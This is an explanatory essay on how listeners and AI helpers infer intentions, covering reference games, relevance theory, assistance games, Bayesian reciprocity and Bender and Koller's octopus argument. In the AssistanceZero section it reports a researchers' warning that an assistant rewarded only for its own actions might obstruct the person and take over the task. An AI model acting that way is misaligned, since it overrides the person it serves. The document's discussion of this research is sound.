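Goodman and Frank discuss the sentence "Some of the letters had checks inside", which listeners normally take to mean that not all of them did. If the speaker has opened every letter, the listener in the model reasons as with "blue" that she would have said "all" if they had all contained checks. If she has opened only a few, she does not know enough to say "all", so the listener can infer much less from her choice of "some". People's judgements changed in this way when experimenters told them how much the speaker had seen.

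To understand an exaggeration, a listener has to infer what the speaker wants to convey. Suppose a woman says that her kettle cost a thousand dollars. A literal listener would believe the price and conclude that she was upset about it. A speaker who only wanted to convey how she felt could therefore say this even if the kettle cost $50. Since hardly any kettle costs $1,000, the pragmatic listener infers that she is probably complaining rather than reporting the price.

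A listener can also combine words with actions. In *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) showed people a human and a robot collecting a gem from a maze of locked doors. In one condition, the human began with an instruction such as "Can you unlock the blue door for me?" A model inferred which gem the pair wanted by multiplying the probability of the instruction by the probability of each later move, and its inferences correlated at 0.96 with people's guesses. The instruction quickly narrowed down the possible gems, and the moves then showed which one the pair wanted.

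### Do people reason like this?

Frank and Goodman recruited 745 people online for their 2012 experiment. Each person saw one set of three objects and bet on the possible answers to a question. One group bet on which word they would use for a particular object. Another group learned that a speaker had used a word the participants didn't know, and bet on which object she meant. Their bets measured how much each object stood out, which Frank and Goodman used as P(m). The third group heard a real word and bet on the object.

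The model's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the speakers' bets and 0.99 with the listeners'. Frank and Goodman had set α to 1 in advance rather than adjusting it to fit the data. But some predictions were easy because the word fitted only one object or ruled one out. Without the predictions of 0 and 100, the correlation for listeners was 0.87.

Even that figure is weak evidence that listeners were thinking about the speaker. Sikos and colleagues point out that such reasoning could not help in about three-quarters of the trials, and that only about 17% were like the "blue" example. They repeated the experiment with 3,374 people and compared the original model with a literal-listener model, which used only the meanings of the words and how much each object stood out. The literal-listener model did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.89 against 0.87.

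The most informative trials had objects such as a blue boot, a blue mitt and a green boot. By the reasoning in the example, either "blue" or "boot" alone should point to the blue boot. Sikos and colleagues tested this in three experiments. In the third, they told participants that a villain had planted a bomb and that defusing it required understanding a colleague's message.

| | Chose the blue boot on hearing "blue" | Chose the blue boot on hearing "boot" |
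|---|---|---|
| Model with α = 1 and no object standing out | 60% | 60% |
| First experiment | 49% | 46% |
| Second experiment | 64% | 45% |
| Third experiment (the bomb) | 61% | 37% |

Listeners seem to have reasoned about the speaker in two of the three experiments when they heard a colour word, but in none when they heard a shape word. The model does not explain this difference. Sikos and colleagues suggest that people expect a noun, so an adjective on its own makes them stop and think.

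The listeners had good reason to consider the speaker's choice of word, because speakers chose carefully. When the target was the blue mitt, 94% of speakers said "mitt", while the model with α = 1 predicts only 67%. Given the speakers' actual choices, a listener who heard "blue" could have inferred the blue boot with a probability of about 0.84, and one who heard "boot" with a probability of about 0.87. People were evidently much better at choosing an informative word than at drawing conclusions from someone else's choice.

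A result near 60% is also ambiguous, because it could mean that every listener leaned slightly towards the blue boot or that a fifth of them worked out the answer and the rest tossed a coin. Cognition and Culture's *Article for November* raises a similar doubt about treating a crowd's choices as the probabilities in one person's head. In *Reasoning in Reference Games*, Franke and Degen (2016) found that a model fitted their data better if it assumed that different people reason to different depths.

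In *High Performance on a Pragmatic Task May Not Be the Result of Successful Reasoning*, Mayn and Demberg (2023) asked participants to explain their answers. In one type of trial, the message was a picture of a red hat, and both a robot and a green monster wore one. Participants knew that the speaker could have sent a picture of the green monster but had no picture of the robot, so the hat should have meant the robot. About 27% of the explanations for these trials had nothing to do with what else the speaker could have sent. Some people chose the robot because its hat faced the same way as the hat in the message. When Mayn and Demberg used plain shapes and colours instead, nearly everyone either guessed or followed the reasoning in the model. So some people do reason this way, but we can't tell from a correct answer alone whether a particular person did.

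### Which words could the speaker have used?

The model's conclusions depend on what else the speaker could have said, and researchers normally have to list the alternatives themselves. In the example, the speaker could use only one word. If she could also say "blue square" or "blue circle", with no penalty for the longer phrases, the probability that "blue" refers to the blue square would fall from 0.60 to 0.56 with α = 1, and from 0.89 to 0.65 with α = 4. In ordinary conversation there is no obvious place to end the list, and Goodman and Frank acknowledge that nobody knows how listeners come up with the alternatives. The calculations also become impractical when there are many possible utterances and meanings.

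A language model can suggest what else the speaker might have said. *On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) used a game in which the speaker gives a clue to a number on a scale, such as one from hot (0) to cold (100). One person gave the clue "early winter" for 70, and people's guesses averaged 76. The researchers had language models propose clues for other numbers and then applied the rational speech act formulas. This improved the models' clues but not the accuracy of their guesses. In one case it made a model less confident about a number at the end of the scale, probably because the alternative clues pointed there too.

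Another weakness is that many later studies estimate α and other parameters from the same data they are trying to explain. In the example, α can be set to match any preference for the blue square between 50% and 100%, so a close fit to that preference alone would be very little evidence for the model. Researchers have also had to extend the model to cover new cases. Some people take "Exactly one letter is connected with some of its circles" to mean that one letter is connected with some but not all of its circles. Bergen, Levy and Goodman (2015), in *Pragmatic Reasoning through Semantic Inference*, argue that the basic model cannot explain certain implicatures inside larger sentences because of how it is built. A version in which the listener is also unsure what the individual words mean can explain them, but the extra flexibility makes it harder to refute.

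### Relevance theory

In Sperber and Wilson's relevance theory, hearers weigh an interpretation's effect on their beliefs against the effort of reaching it. Anyone who speaks to you is asking for your attention, which gives you reason to expect something worth the effort. Hearers therefore consider interpretations in the order they come to mind and stop at the first one that meets this expectation, so they do not have to compare everything the speaker might have said.

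In one of Sperber and Wilson's examples, someone offered a cup of coffee replies, "Coffee would keep me awake." The fact alone is hardly worth stating. Late in the evening, the host will probably think first that the guest wants to sleep, and so take the reply as a refusal. That answers the question, so the host looks no further. But if the host knows that the guest has to drive through the night, the host will first think that the guest wants to stay awake, and take the reply as an acceptance.

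The hearer can reasonably stop at this interpretation because a considerate speaker who meant something else would have avoided words that suggested it first. So in relevance theory, too, the hearer relies on an assumption about the speaker. But the theory is mainly concerned with the hearer's effort, whereas C(u) in the rational speech act model represents the speaker's effort.

One result from Sikos and colleagues fits relevance theory fairly well. When the objects were two identical blue boots and a blue mitt, and the word was "blue", 79% of listeners chose the mitt. The rational speech act model gives the mitt only 24% if no object stands out, since a speaker who meant it could have said "mitt", and still only about 58% after allowing for how much the mitt stood out. The listeners may have chosen the first object that caught their eye, or they may have reasoned that the speaker must mean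 one particular object and that, since nobody could tell the boots apart, it had to be the mitt.

Relevance theory is harder to test than the rational speech act model because it has no agreed way to measure the benefit of an interpretation or the effort of reaching it. A theorist can often explain afterwards why a hearer stopped at a particular interpretation, but cannot calculate in advance what proportion of hearers will stop there.

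### Conventions

Perhaps listeners usually don't need to reason about the speaker. "Could you close the door?" is such a common request that people can learn its purpose much as they learn a word. "Are you able to close the door?" has almost the same literal meaning but sounds much more like a real question. If listeners worked out the request from the literal meaning each time, the two sentences should work about equally well as requests.

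The linguist Stephen Levinson similarly argues that hearers take "some" to mean "some but not all" by default, without considering the particular speaker, and drop this interpretation if the context conflicts with it. Other linguists attribute the "not all" to the grammar of the sentence. On either view, understanding "some" is more like following one of the scripts that observers can use to predict behaviour than like inferring a goal.

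Research on children suggests that convention and reasoning both play a part. In one study that Goodman and Frank review, most five-year-olds accepted "some of the horses jumped over the fence" when all three horses had jumped. Yet three-year-olds show signs of making the right inference in games like the one with the blue square, where they can see all the possible objects. One explanation is that young children can already reason about what a speaker chose not to say, but don't yet know enough about the language to compare "some" with "all".

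Goodman and Frank also suggest that repeated inferences can gradually change what a word means. So even if an interpretation is conventional now, earlier speakers and hearers may have reached it by reasoning about each other.

### What evidence would separate the three accounts?

If an interpretation rests only on convention, it should not depend on what the speaker knows, and it should disappear when there are no words. Bohn and Frank tested both predictions in *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action* (2025). A cartoon animal stood between two tables. One table had a single toy, and the other had an identical toy and a different one. The animal turned to the table with two toys and asked for a "dax". If it had wanted the toy on both tables, it could have turned to the table with only that toy, so it probably wanted the other one.

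Participants chose the toy that this reasoning predicts about 80% of the time. They did so about as often when the animal only looked at the table (81%) or only pointed at it (77%), with a caption asking participants to give it the toy it wanted. In a second experiment with 40 people, the figure was 67% in the ordinary version, but 51% when a barrier hid the other table from the animal and 45% when the toy on that table appeared only after the animal had turned. Participants were also more likely to make the inference when the animal acted intentionally, with the largest difference being 80% against 53%. No familiar convention links turning to a table with wanting the toy found only there, so participants must have considered what the animal could see and what it meant to do.

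*Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* (2025) used both children and adults as speakers and found that listeners' interpretations also depend on how well they think the speaker can reason. These results count against the idea that convention explains everything, but they come from unusual situations in which participants had no convention to rely on. Levinson could still be right that people automatically take "some" to mean "not all", since they might then revise that interpretation based on what the speaker knows about the letters. Reading times or eye movements could test this, because the "not all" interpretation should then appear briefly even when the speaker has opened only a few letters.

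An experimenter could distinguish the rational speech act model from relevance theory by changing only what else the speaker could have said. Mayn and Demberg did this by giving the speaker a picture of the robot to send, so that the red hat no longer pointed to the robot. Participants still did better on these trials than on harder ones, but their advantage fell by about half, from 2.16 to 1.15 on a log-odds scale. Most of those who still chose the robot for some other reason went by its resemblance to the message. The drop suggests that the alternatives matter, but it would not refute relevance theory, because Sperber and Wilson also expect hearers to allow for what the speaker was able to say.

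Changing the listener's effort would be a better test of relevance theory. People who are distracted or in a hurry should settle for an interpretation that comes to mind sooner, and people with more at stake should look further. The bomb story was meant to raise the stakes, but listeners chose the blue boot no more often than before. This is weak evidence against the prediction, because the danger was imaginary and participants found the task only slightly more engaging (an average rating of 88 out of 100, up from 81). The rational speech act model describes what a listener should conclude, not the mental steps involved, so it makes no prediction here unless researchers add one. It could therefore be right about what listeners conclude when they think carefully, while relevance theory is right about how much thinking they usually do.

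## Why does cooperation depend on inferring intentions?

A host who hears "Pass the fish" wants the guest to have it, so the host only has to work out which dish the guest means. When people's interests conflict, the listener also has to judge whether to trust the speaker. For example, a lender may hear the same promise from a borrower who intends to repay and from one who does not.

Some kinds of cooperation fail unless people infer each other's intentions, but people can also cooperate without inferring anything about each other. Drivers keep to one side of the road out of habit, and a shopkeeper can serve a customer without wondering about his motives.

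### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person knows what she wants and a helper has to find out while helping. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out the game for a person and a robot:

- The person and the robot act in the same environment, and each sees what the other does.
- A number or set of numbers, θ, describes what the person wants. She knows θ, while the robot starts with only a probability for each value it might have.
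- After each step, both receive the same reward, which depends on the true value of θ.

The robot therefore does badly if it confidently pursues a wrong guess. It has a reason to learn, and the person has a reason to act in ways that inform it. *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) explains that this is why the name includes the word "cooperative".

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning does not by itself produce a helper. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning could infer the reward function behind the behaviour, but if it adopted that function as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself instead of making it for the person. A less obvious problem is that the usual methods assume the person acts as if nobody were watching. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible never shows the robot where she keeps the spare packets, so she teaches it less than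 she could.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate the value of teaching with an example in which a person and a robot make office supplies. The person goes first and can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples.

Working alone, she would make two staples. A robot that expects this learns only that θ is below 0.5. If it began by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely, its average estimate is now 0.25, and it makes 90 staples. If she makes one of each instead, the robot concludes that she values the two equally and makes 50 of each.

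| The person makes | Worth to her | The robot then makes | Worth to her | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.10 on the robot's. When both play as well as possible, she makes one of each whenever θ is between about 0.45 and 0.55. Her action then works like an utterance in the rational speech act model, since she chooses it partly for its effect on what the robot believes. In a cooking example in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the person does nothing for a turn. Waiting does not help make the meal, but picking up an ingredient would be more likely to confuse the robot about which recipe she wants.

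Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a person steering a robot around a map while it learned which places she valued. A person who only wanted reward went straight to the best place and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest. One who wanted to teach visited both good areas. Across 500 random sets of preferences, the robot estimated the person's preferences more accurately and got better results when she chose teaching routes. These routes worked best when the robot expected her to be fairly rational but not perfectly rational, because a robot that expects random moves learns nothing from them, and one that expects perfection predicts the same route for many different preferences.

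### Treating an action as a message

A robot that assumes the person is acting alone may be impossible to correct. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a person and a robot taking turns to build one of two shapes out of blocks. Two blocks are already stacked. To make shape A, the next block has to go at the side. Shape B needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. The person wants A and puts a block at the side.

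Someone who wants A and makes no mistakes always puts the block on the side, while someone who wants B and is not thinking about the robot does so half the time. If the robot's initial probability for A was b, seeing the block on the side raises it to 2b / (1 + b). With b = 0.30 this is 0.46, so the robot completes B. Putting the block on top would have been even worse, because that rules out A. If b is below one third, no move by a person who wants A will stop the robot from building B.

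A robot that treats the move as a message can avoid this. A person who wanted B and wanted to make that clear would have put the block on top, which fits only B, so putting it at the side must mean A. A listener uses the same reasoning to get from "blue" to the blue square. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that in a certain class of assistance games, one round of this reasoning identifies the goal after a single move and leads to the best possible joint strategy.

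The conclusion is reliable only if the person chooses her moves with the robot in mind. Someone who wants B and isn't thinking about the robot will put the block at the side half the time, and the robot will then build A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge that other researchers have doubted the value of such robots for this reason. They reply that even when the assumption is inaccurate, the robot at least responds to what the person does, so she has more control over the result. Speakers in the reference games chose their words carefully, which gives the assumption some support.

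### Helping someone build a house

Finding the best strategy in an assistance game usually takes far too much computation, because the robot has to plan for everything it might learn. Earlier experiments therefore used fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant for the building game Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A neural network predicted which block belonged in each position and what the person would do next, based on the building so far. A search program used these predictions to choose the assistant's actions.

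A simulated person took an average of 245 actions when building a house alone and 179 with the assistant, which built 26% of the house. A second assistant saved only about four actions. It was trained to imitate an expert human helper, much as developers train chatbots on examples of good answers. Real participants rated the first assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the second 1.7 and the human expert 4.0. They were impressed that the first assistant often removed the rest of its misplaced blocks after they broke one or two. The comparison may be a little unfair to imitation, since Laidlaw and colleagues had recorded the expert in only nine sessions.

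The choice of simulated person also mattered. Models that assumed people build almost optimally predicted real players' actions poorly and built houses much faster than those players did. The best assistants were trained with a simulated person that combined imitation of real players with planning. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried rewarding the assistant only for its own actions. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by preventing the person from building and doing the work itself.

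They suggest training language models in the same way, with chat messages as the moves and a task that only the user knows as the goal. A model trained like this would have a reason to ask a question when a request is unclear.

### Following an ambiguous instruction

People often find it easier to say what they want than to demonstrate it, but they leave a lot out. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) built a helper that uses a person's words and actions together. They tested it in the maze of keys, doors and gems that Ying and colleagues had used to study how observers infer a team's goal. This time the helper belonged to the team and had to decide what to do.

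1. For each gem the person might want, a planner works out what the person and the helper should each do to get it.
2. The inverse-planning formula gives the probability of the person's moves so far under each of these plans.
3. The program selects the actions in each plan that are worth mentioning, such as handing over a key. A language model then estimates how likely the person would be to describe some of them in the words she used.
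4. The program multiplies the results: P(goal | moves, instruction) ∝ P(goal) × P(moves | plan) × P(instruction | plan).

The helper ignores its own moves when it infers which gem the person wants. Otherwise, if it had been standing still, it might conclude that she wanted one she could reach without help.

In one puzzle, the person asks "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are three red keys. A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the helper can choose between them. Suppose the person needs one red key to reach the yellow gem, a different red key to reach the red gem, a blue key to reach the blue gem, and no key to reach the green gem. At the start, all four gems are equally likely to be her goal. She then walks toward the yellow and green gems before asking for the key.

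| Gem | Probability of her moves | Probability of her instruction | Product | Probability that she wants it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.240 | 0.82 |
| Red | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.040 | 0.14 |
| Green | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.012 | 0.04 |
| Blue | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

Based on her moves alone, the yellow and green gems would be equally likely, at 0.43 each. Her instruction alone would leave yellow and red tied at 0.48. Together, the moves and the instruction make yellow by far the most likely, so the helper fetches the red key she needs for the yellow gem.

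The helper can act while still unsure of the person's goal. It calculates how much effort each of its possible actions would require from the team on average, weighting every goal by its probability, and chooses the action that requires the least. In another puzzle, the person asks it to unlock a red door, but there are two. One leads to both the blue gem and the green gem, so the helper unlocks that one without needing to know which gem she wants.

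Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the helper with 100 people on 30 puzzles. They also tested versions of the helper that used only the moves or only the instruction, and GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI language model that accepts images. GPT-4V received the rules, the instruction and a picture of the final position.

| | Probability given to the true goal | Share of its chosen actions that were right | Share of the right actions that it chose |
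|---|---|---|---|
| Moves and instruction | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Instruction only | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Moves only | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4V alone | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 |

With four gems, guessing would give the true goal a probability of 0.25, and no method could reach 1 because some puzzles left several gems possible. A helper that took the instruction literally and satisfied it in the easiest way needed plans about 1.55 times as long. The combined method also did best in a simulated household. In one example, the person puts three plates on a table and asks for "the forks and knives", and the helper has to infer that she wants three of each.

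GPT-4V's low score is weak evidence that language models cannot infer intentions. It often misread the picture, for instance overlooking which door blocked which gem, whereas the combined system started with an exact description of the maze. GPT-4V is also far behind current models. Comparing the combined system with its two partial versions is more informative, because they differed only in whether they used the moves, the instruction or both. This comparison shows that the moves and the instruction each provided information that the other lacked.

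The researchers made the problem easier by giving the system a list of at most 12 possible goals and deciding which actions were worth mentioning. A human helper would often ask "Which key?", but the system could not.

### Helping without knowing the goal

Sometimes a helper doesn't need to know what a person is trying to do. Holding a door open for someone who is carrying boxes helps them wherever they are going. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) turns this into a general method by training an assistant to increase a person's empowerment, which is the influence their actions have on what happens later. The method did better than earlier ones in a grid world with obstacles and also worked in a cooperative cooking game. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies a similar idea to a coding assistant. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it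 to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and they accepted a larger share of them.

These results count against the view that a helper must always infer a goal. However, the proof in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* that empowerment benefits people on average assumes that their preferences are spread evenly over all possible outcomes, whereas real people care about some outcomes and not at all about others.

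*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. If every action has a predictable result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different futures a person can bring about. An assistant that lets someone reach any one of four gems gives them 2 bits. A panel of ten light switches can produce 1,024 patterns, so it gives them 10 bits, even if they have no interest in the lights. An assistant that maximised empowerment would therefore provide the panel. In randomly generated environments, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found that empowerment was correlated with people's ability to reach their goals, but the same situation scored highest on both measures only about half the time. A helper can therefore do without knowing a particular person's goal, but it needs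 some idea of what people tend to want.

### Deciding whom to trust

An assistance game gives the helper and the person the same reward. Suppose instead that Alice and Bob have separate interests and take turns in a game. On each turn, a player can either pay 1 to give the other 3 or keep the money. If both always give, each gains 2 for every pair of turns. But each would do better by accepting the other's gifts and never giving.

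Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, designed a player for such situations, which they call the Bayesian Reciprocator. It values another player's payoff in proportion to its belief that the other player is of the same type as itself:

utility = own payoff + (probability that the other is of the same type) × (the other's payoff)

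If this probability is b, giving is worth 3b − 1, so a Bayesian Reciprocator gives only when b is greater than 1/3. Another player is of the same type if it follows this rule too. There are also selfish players, who value only their own payoff, and altruists, who value everyone's equally.

Bob is a Bayesian Reciprocator who has just met Alice. He thinks the probability is 0.50 that she is also a Bayesian Reciprocator, 0.25 that she is selfish and 0.25 that she is an altruist. Players do the opposite of what they intend 5% of the time, and nobody else can tell when. If Alice refuses to give on the first turn, either she is selfish or she has made a mistake. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she is a Bayesian Reciprocator falls to (0.50 × 0.05) / (0.50 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.05), which is about 0.09.

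| What Bob has seen | Same type | Selfish | Altruist | Does Bob give next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Yes |
| Alice gives on the first turn | 0.66 | 0.02 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Alice refuses on the first turn | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.05 | No |
| Bob refuses first, then Alice refuses | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0.02 | Yes |

The last row shows why Bob also has to infer what Alice believes about him. Suppose Bob moved first and refused by mistake. If Alice is a Bayesian Reciprocator, she now thinks he is probably selfish, so she should refuse too. Bob would expect the same refusal from someone of his own type, so it gives him no reason to think she is selfish.

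Bob gives on his next turn. A selfish player would almost never do that, so Alice raises her probability that he is the same type as her from 0.09 to 0.50, and she starts giving too. If Bob had ignored what Alice thought of him, he would have taken her refusal as a sign of selfishness, and they would probably have kept refusing each other.

This could lead to an endless series, since what Alice thinks of Bob depends on what she believes he thinks of her, and so on. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues avoid this by having each player work out what an outsider would conclude after seeing only what both players saw. This plays the same role as the shared basis in Lewis's account of common ground.

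### Competing with simpler rules

Long before this model, researchers had shown that much simpler rules can sustain cooperation. The following rules involve no beliefs about the other player.

| Rule | What the player does after cooperating in the first round |
|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | Copies the other player's last move |
| Generous tit-for-tat | Does the same, but forgives about two refusals in three |
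| Win-stay, lose-shift | Cooperates if both players made the same choice last time |
| Forgiver | Cooperates unless it cooperated last time and the other player did not |

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested these rules and several others in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a player who cooperates loses something but gives the other player a larger benefit. They simulated evolution in a population of 100 players, who were more likely to copy a type that had earned more.

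Among the simple rules alone, win-stay, lose-shift became the most common when both players chose at once, and Forgiver did when they took turns. This happened only if games were long, mistakes were rare and the benefit of cooperation was large compared with what the cooperator gave up. Otherwise, players who never cooperated took over. When the researchers added Bayesian Reciprocators, cooperation also survived in shorter games, with smaller benefits and with more mistakes. The simple cooperative rules failed once more than 10% of actions were mistakes, while the Bayesian Reciprocator still won at two to three times that rate.

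Mistakes are a particular problem for tit-for-tat. If two tit-for-tat players take turns and one refuses by accident, they copy each other's refusals until another accident breaks the chain. Bob's response depends on what he has already seen. If Alice had given once before refusing, his belief would have fallen only to 0.50, and he would have kept giving. Players who follow more flexible rules can forgive too, but they forgive a habitual cheat as readily as a friend who refused by accident.

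The Bayesian Reciprocator can also play unfamiliar games. In a second set of simulations, each decision was new, with different costs, benefits, options and recipients. Tit-for-tat cannot play such games unless someone labels one of the options as cooperation, but the Bayesian Reciprocator needs only the payoffs. In a population with selfish and altruistic players, it became the most common type as long as each pair played at least three rounds.

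People also learn about someone by watching how that person treats others. Even when each pair of players met only once, Bayesian Reciprocators did well if other players could observe enough of the interactions. An observer who saw Alice refuse to help someone known to be selfish would not think much worse of her. Under a rule that only counted refusals, this refusal would count against her as much as any other.

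The advantage has limits. Selfish players won when pairs played only one or two rounds in private. In the public games, they also won when players misperceived 7.5% or more of the actions they saw, because the players then reached different conclusions while believing that they had all seen the same thing. It also helped Bayesian Reciprocators that the types of player they considered were the ones in the tournament. A real stranger may have motives that nobody has thought of. Changing the initial probability from 0.50 made little difference to the results.

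It is also unclear how much of the success in the prisoner's dilemma came from theory of mind. The simple rules used only the last round, while the Bayesian Reciprocator used everything it had seen. A rule with a longer memory might tolerate mistakes about as well without attributing preferences. The results in new games are better evidence for theory of mind, because a player has to work out what an unfamiliar choice reveals about the person who made it.

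A Bayesian Reciprocator can understand someone without caring about them. Under its formula, it would sacrifice nothing to help a person it was certain was an unconditional altruist, because that person is not of its type.

### Communication, commitment and institutions

Two people can understand each other well and still fail to cooperate. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) lists understanding as one of four capabilities that cooperation may require, along with communication, commitment and institutions. In one of its examples, a self-driving car needs understanding to judge whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed the car, and communication to warn the cars behind it about debris on the road.

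Commitment matters when one driver wants to cross several lanes of heavy traffic. A second driver might make room, but only if the first will keep moving and not stay in their lane. The second driver may fully understand what the first wants, including the temptation to stay. More understanding would not help, because the first driver has no way to make a promise that the second can rely on. Governments have a similar problem when they agree to share medical supplies in a pandemic, since they all know how strong the pressure to break the agreement will be once people are dying.

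Institutions include informal norms and formal systems such as laws. A road charge, for example, can reduce congestion that no driver could prevent by understanding other drivers. Dafoe and colleagues warn that the capabilities used for cooperation can also help a group exclude or coerce outsiders, and knowing what people want can make it easier to deceive them.

Institutions can also reduce the need to infer intentions. At a working traffic light, a driver doesn't have to know where anyone else is going. But if a police officer waves the driver through a red light, the rule about red lights isn't enough, and the driver has to recognise what the officer wants.

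## Can a system that has seen only text learn what speakers mean?

A helper who hears "Can you pass me the red key?" can also see where the person is walking and which doors are locked. During pretraining, a text-only language model has only the words. The linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argued in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) that such a system cannot learn meaning, however much text it has. But in a 2022 survey that van Duijn and colleagues cite, about half of the specialists in language technology agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

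### Bender and Koller's argument

Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intentions, which they write as M ⊆ E × I. E is the set of expressions, I is the set of communicative intentions, and M contains every pair (e, i) in which a speaker can use e to convey i. For example, M pairs "Could you close the door?" with the intention of getting the hearer to close it, and also with the intention of finding out whether the hearer is able to. Understanding an utterance means getting from e to i. The argument then has four steps:

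1. Meaning is the relation between expressions and communicative intentions.
2. Communicative intentions are about things outside language, such as a window that someone wants open, a bank account or an imaginary situation.
3. Text on its own is only form, and it gives a learner no access to the intentions or to the things they are about.
4. A learner with nothing but text therefore cannot learn the relation.

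Bender and Koller say the same of conventional meanings, because these also connect words to things outside language. They do not think more text would help, since it would only be more form. But they limit the argument to systems trained only to predict text, and allow that a system might learn some meaning from text combined with photographs, or from conversations that record whether the speakers achieved their goals.

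They also point to children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it, and infants in English-speaking homes learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a person who played with them but not from a screen. This is good evidence about how children learn, but weak evidence about what other learners could do. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023) observe in *Large Language Models* that language models have become fluent without the senses, movement and company that children have, though they need far more language than children do.

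### The Chinese room, the dictionary and the octopus

Bender and Koller built on two older thought experiments. In 1980, the philosopher John Searle imagined someone who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rule book for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and the person follows the rules to send back answers as good as a Chinese speaker's, but understands none of it. Searle concluded that manipulating symbols by rules, which is all a computer program does, is not enough for understanding.

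In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols inside a computer could be about anything, which he called the symbol grounding problem. He compared the computer to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more unfamiliar characters. Harnad thought the problem could be solved by linking the symbols to things a machine senses and recognises with neural networks.

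In Bender and Koller's version, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at detecting patterns and learns to predict B's replies to A. It then cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

- **Small talk.** A and B used to exchange trivial news in the evenings, and the octopus can produce more of it. Such messages serve mainly to keep people company, so they only need to be coherent.
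- **The coconut catapult.** A sends instructions for a catapult she has invented and asks how B got on with it. The octopus does not know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so it answers "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did. A may well be satisfied, because she assumes that the sender had something in mind. Bender and Koller use this to show that a reader can find meaning in a message that its sender did not put there.
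- **The bear.** A bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon. A useful answer now depends on knowing what bears and sticks are like, and Bender and Koller expect the octopus to fail.

| | What is missing | Does the system respond as well as a person? | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese room | Understanding | Yes, by assumption | Any computer program |
| Chinese dictionary | A link between symbols and things | Harnad's question does not depend on it | Programs that manipulate symbols |
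| Octopus | A link between words and speakers' intentions | Only until a reply depends on the world | Systems trained only on form |

Unlike Searle, then, Bender and Koller made a prediction about behaviour.

### The prediction about behaviour

They tested it on GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. When they told the model about the bear and the sticks, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Given a more elaborate prompt, it suggested punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. They also had it complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number. They argued that such problems were beyond any pure language model.

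This turned out to be wrong. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, points out that language models have since learned to add. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, noted that models already gave plausible answers to questions about coconut catapults. Today's chatbots routinely handle such practical requests.

Bender and Koller had expected the octopus to fail because people constantly form new intentions, so it would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. But a learner that finds a rule does not have to memorise every case. Children, for example, learn a method of addition that fits on a single page and works for all one million pairs of numbers from 0 to 999.

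The island setting also puts the octopus at a disadvantage compared with a language model. In *The Singleton Fallacy*, Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) suppose that the octopus had also spent 20 years reading everything that passed through a transatlantic internet cable. It would then have read a great deal about bears, sticks and people who survived animal attacks. The original octopus might fail simply because A and B had never discussed bears. B might have no good advice either. In *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding*, Sugawara and Tsugita (2023) object that even a human can fail a test of this kind.

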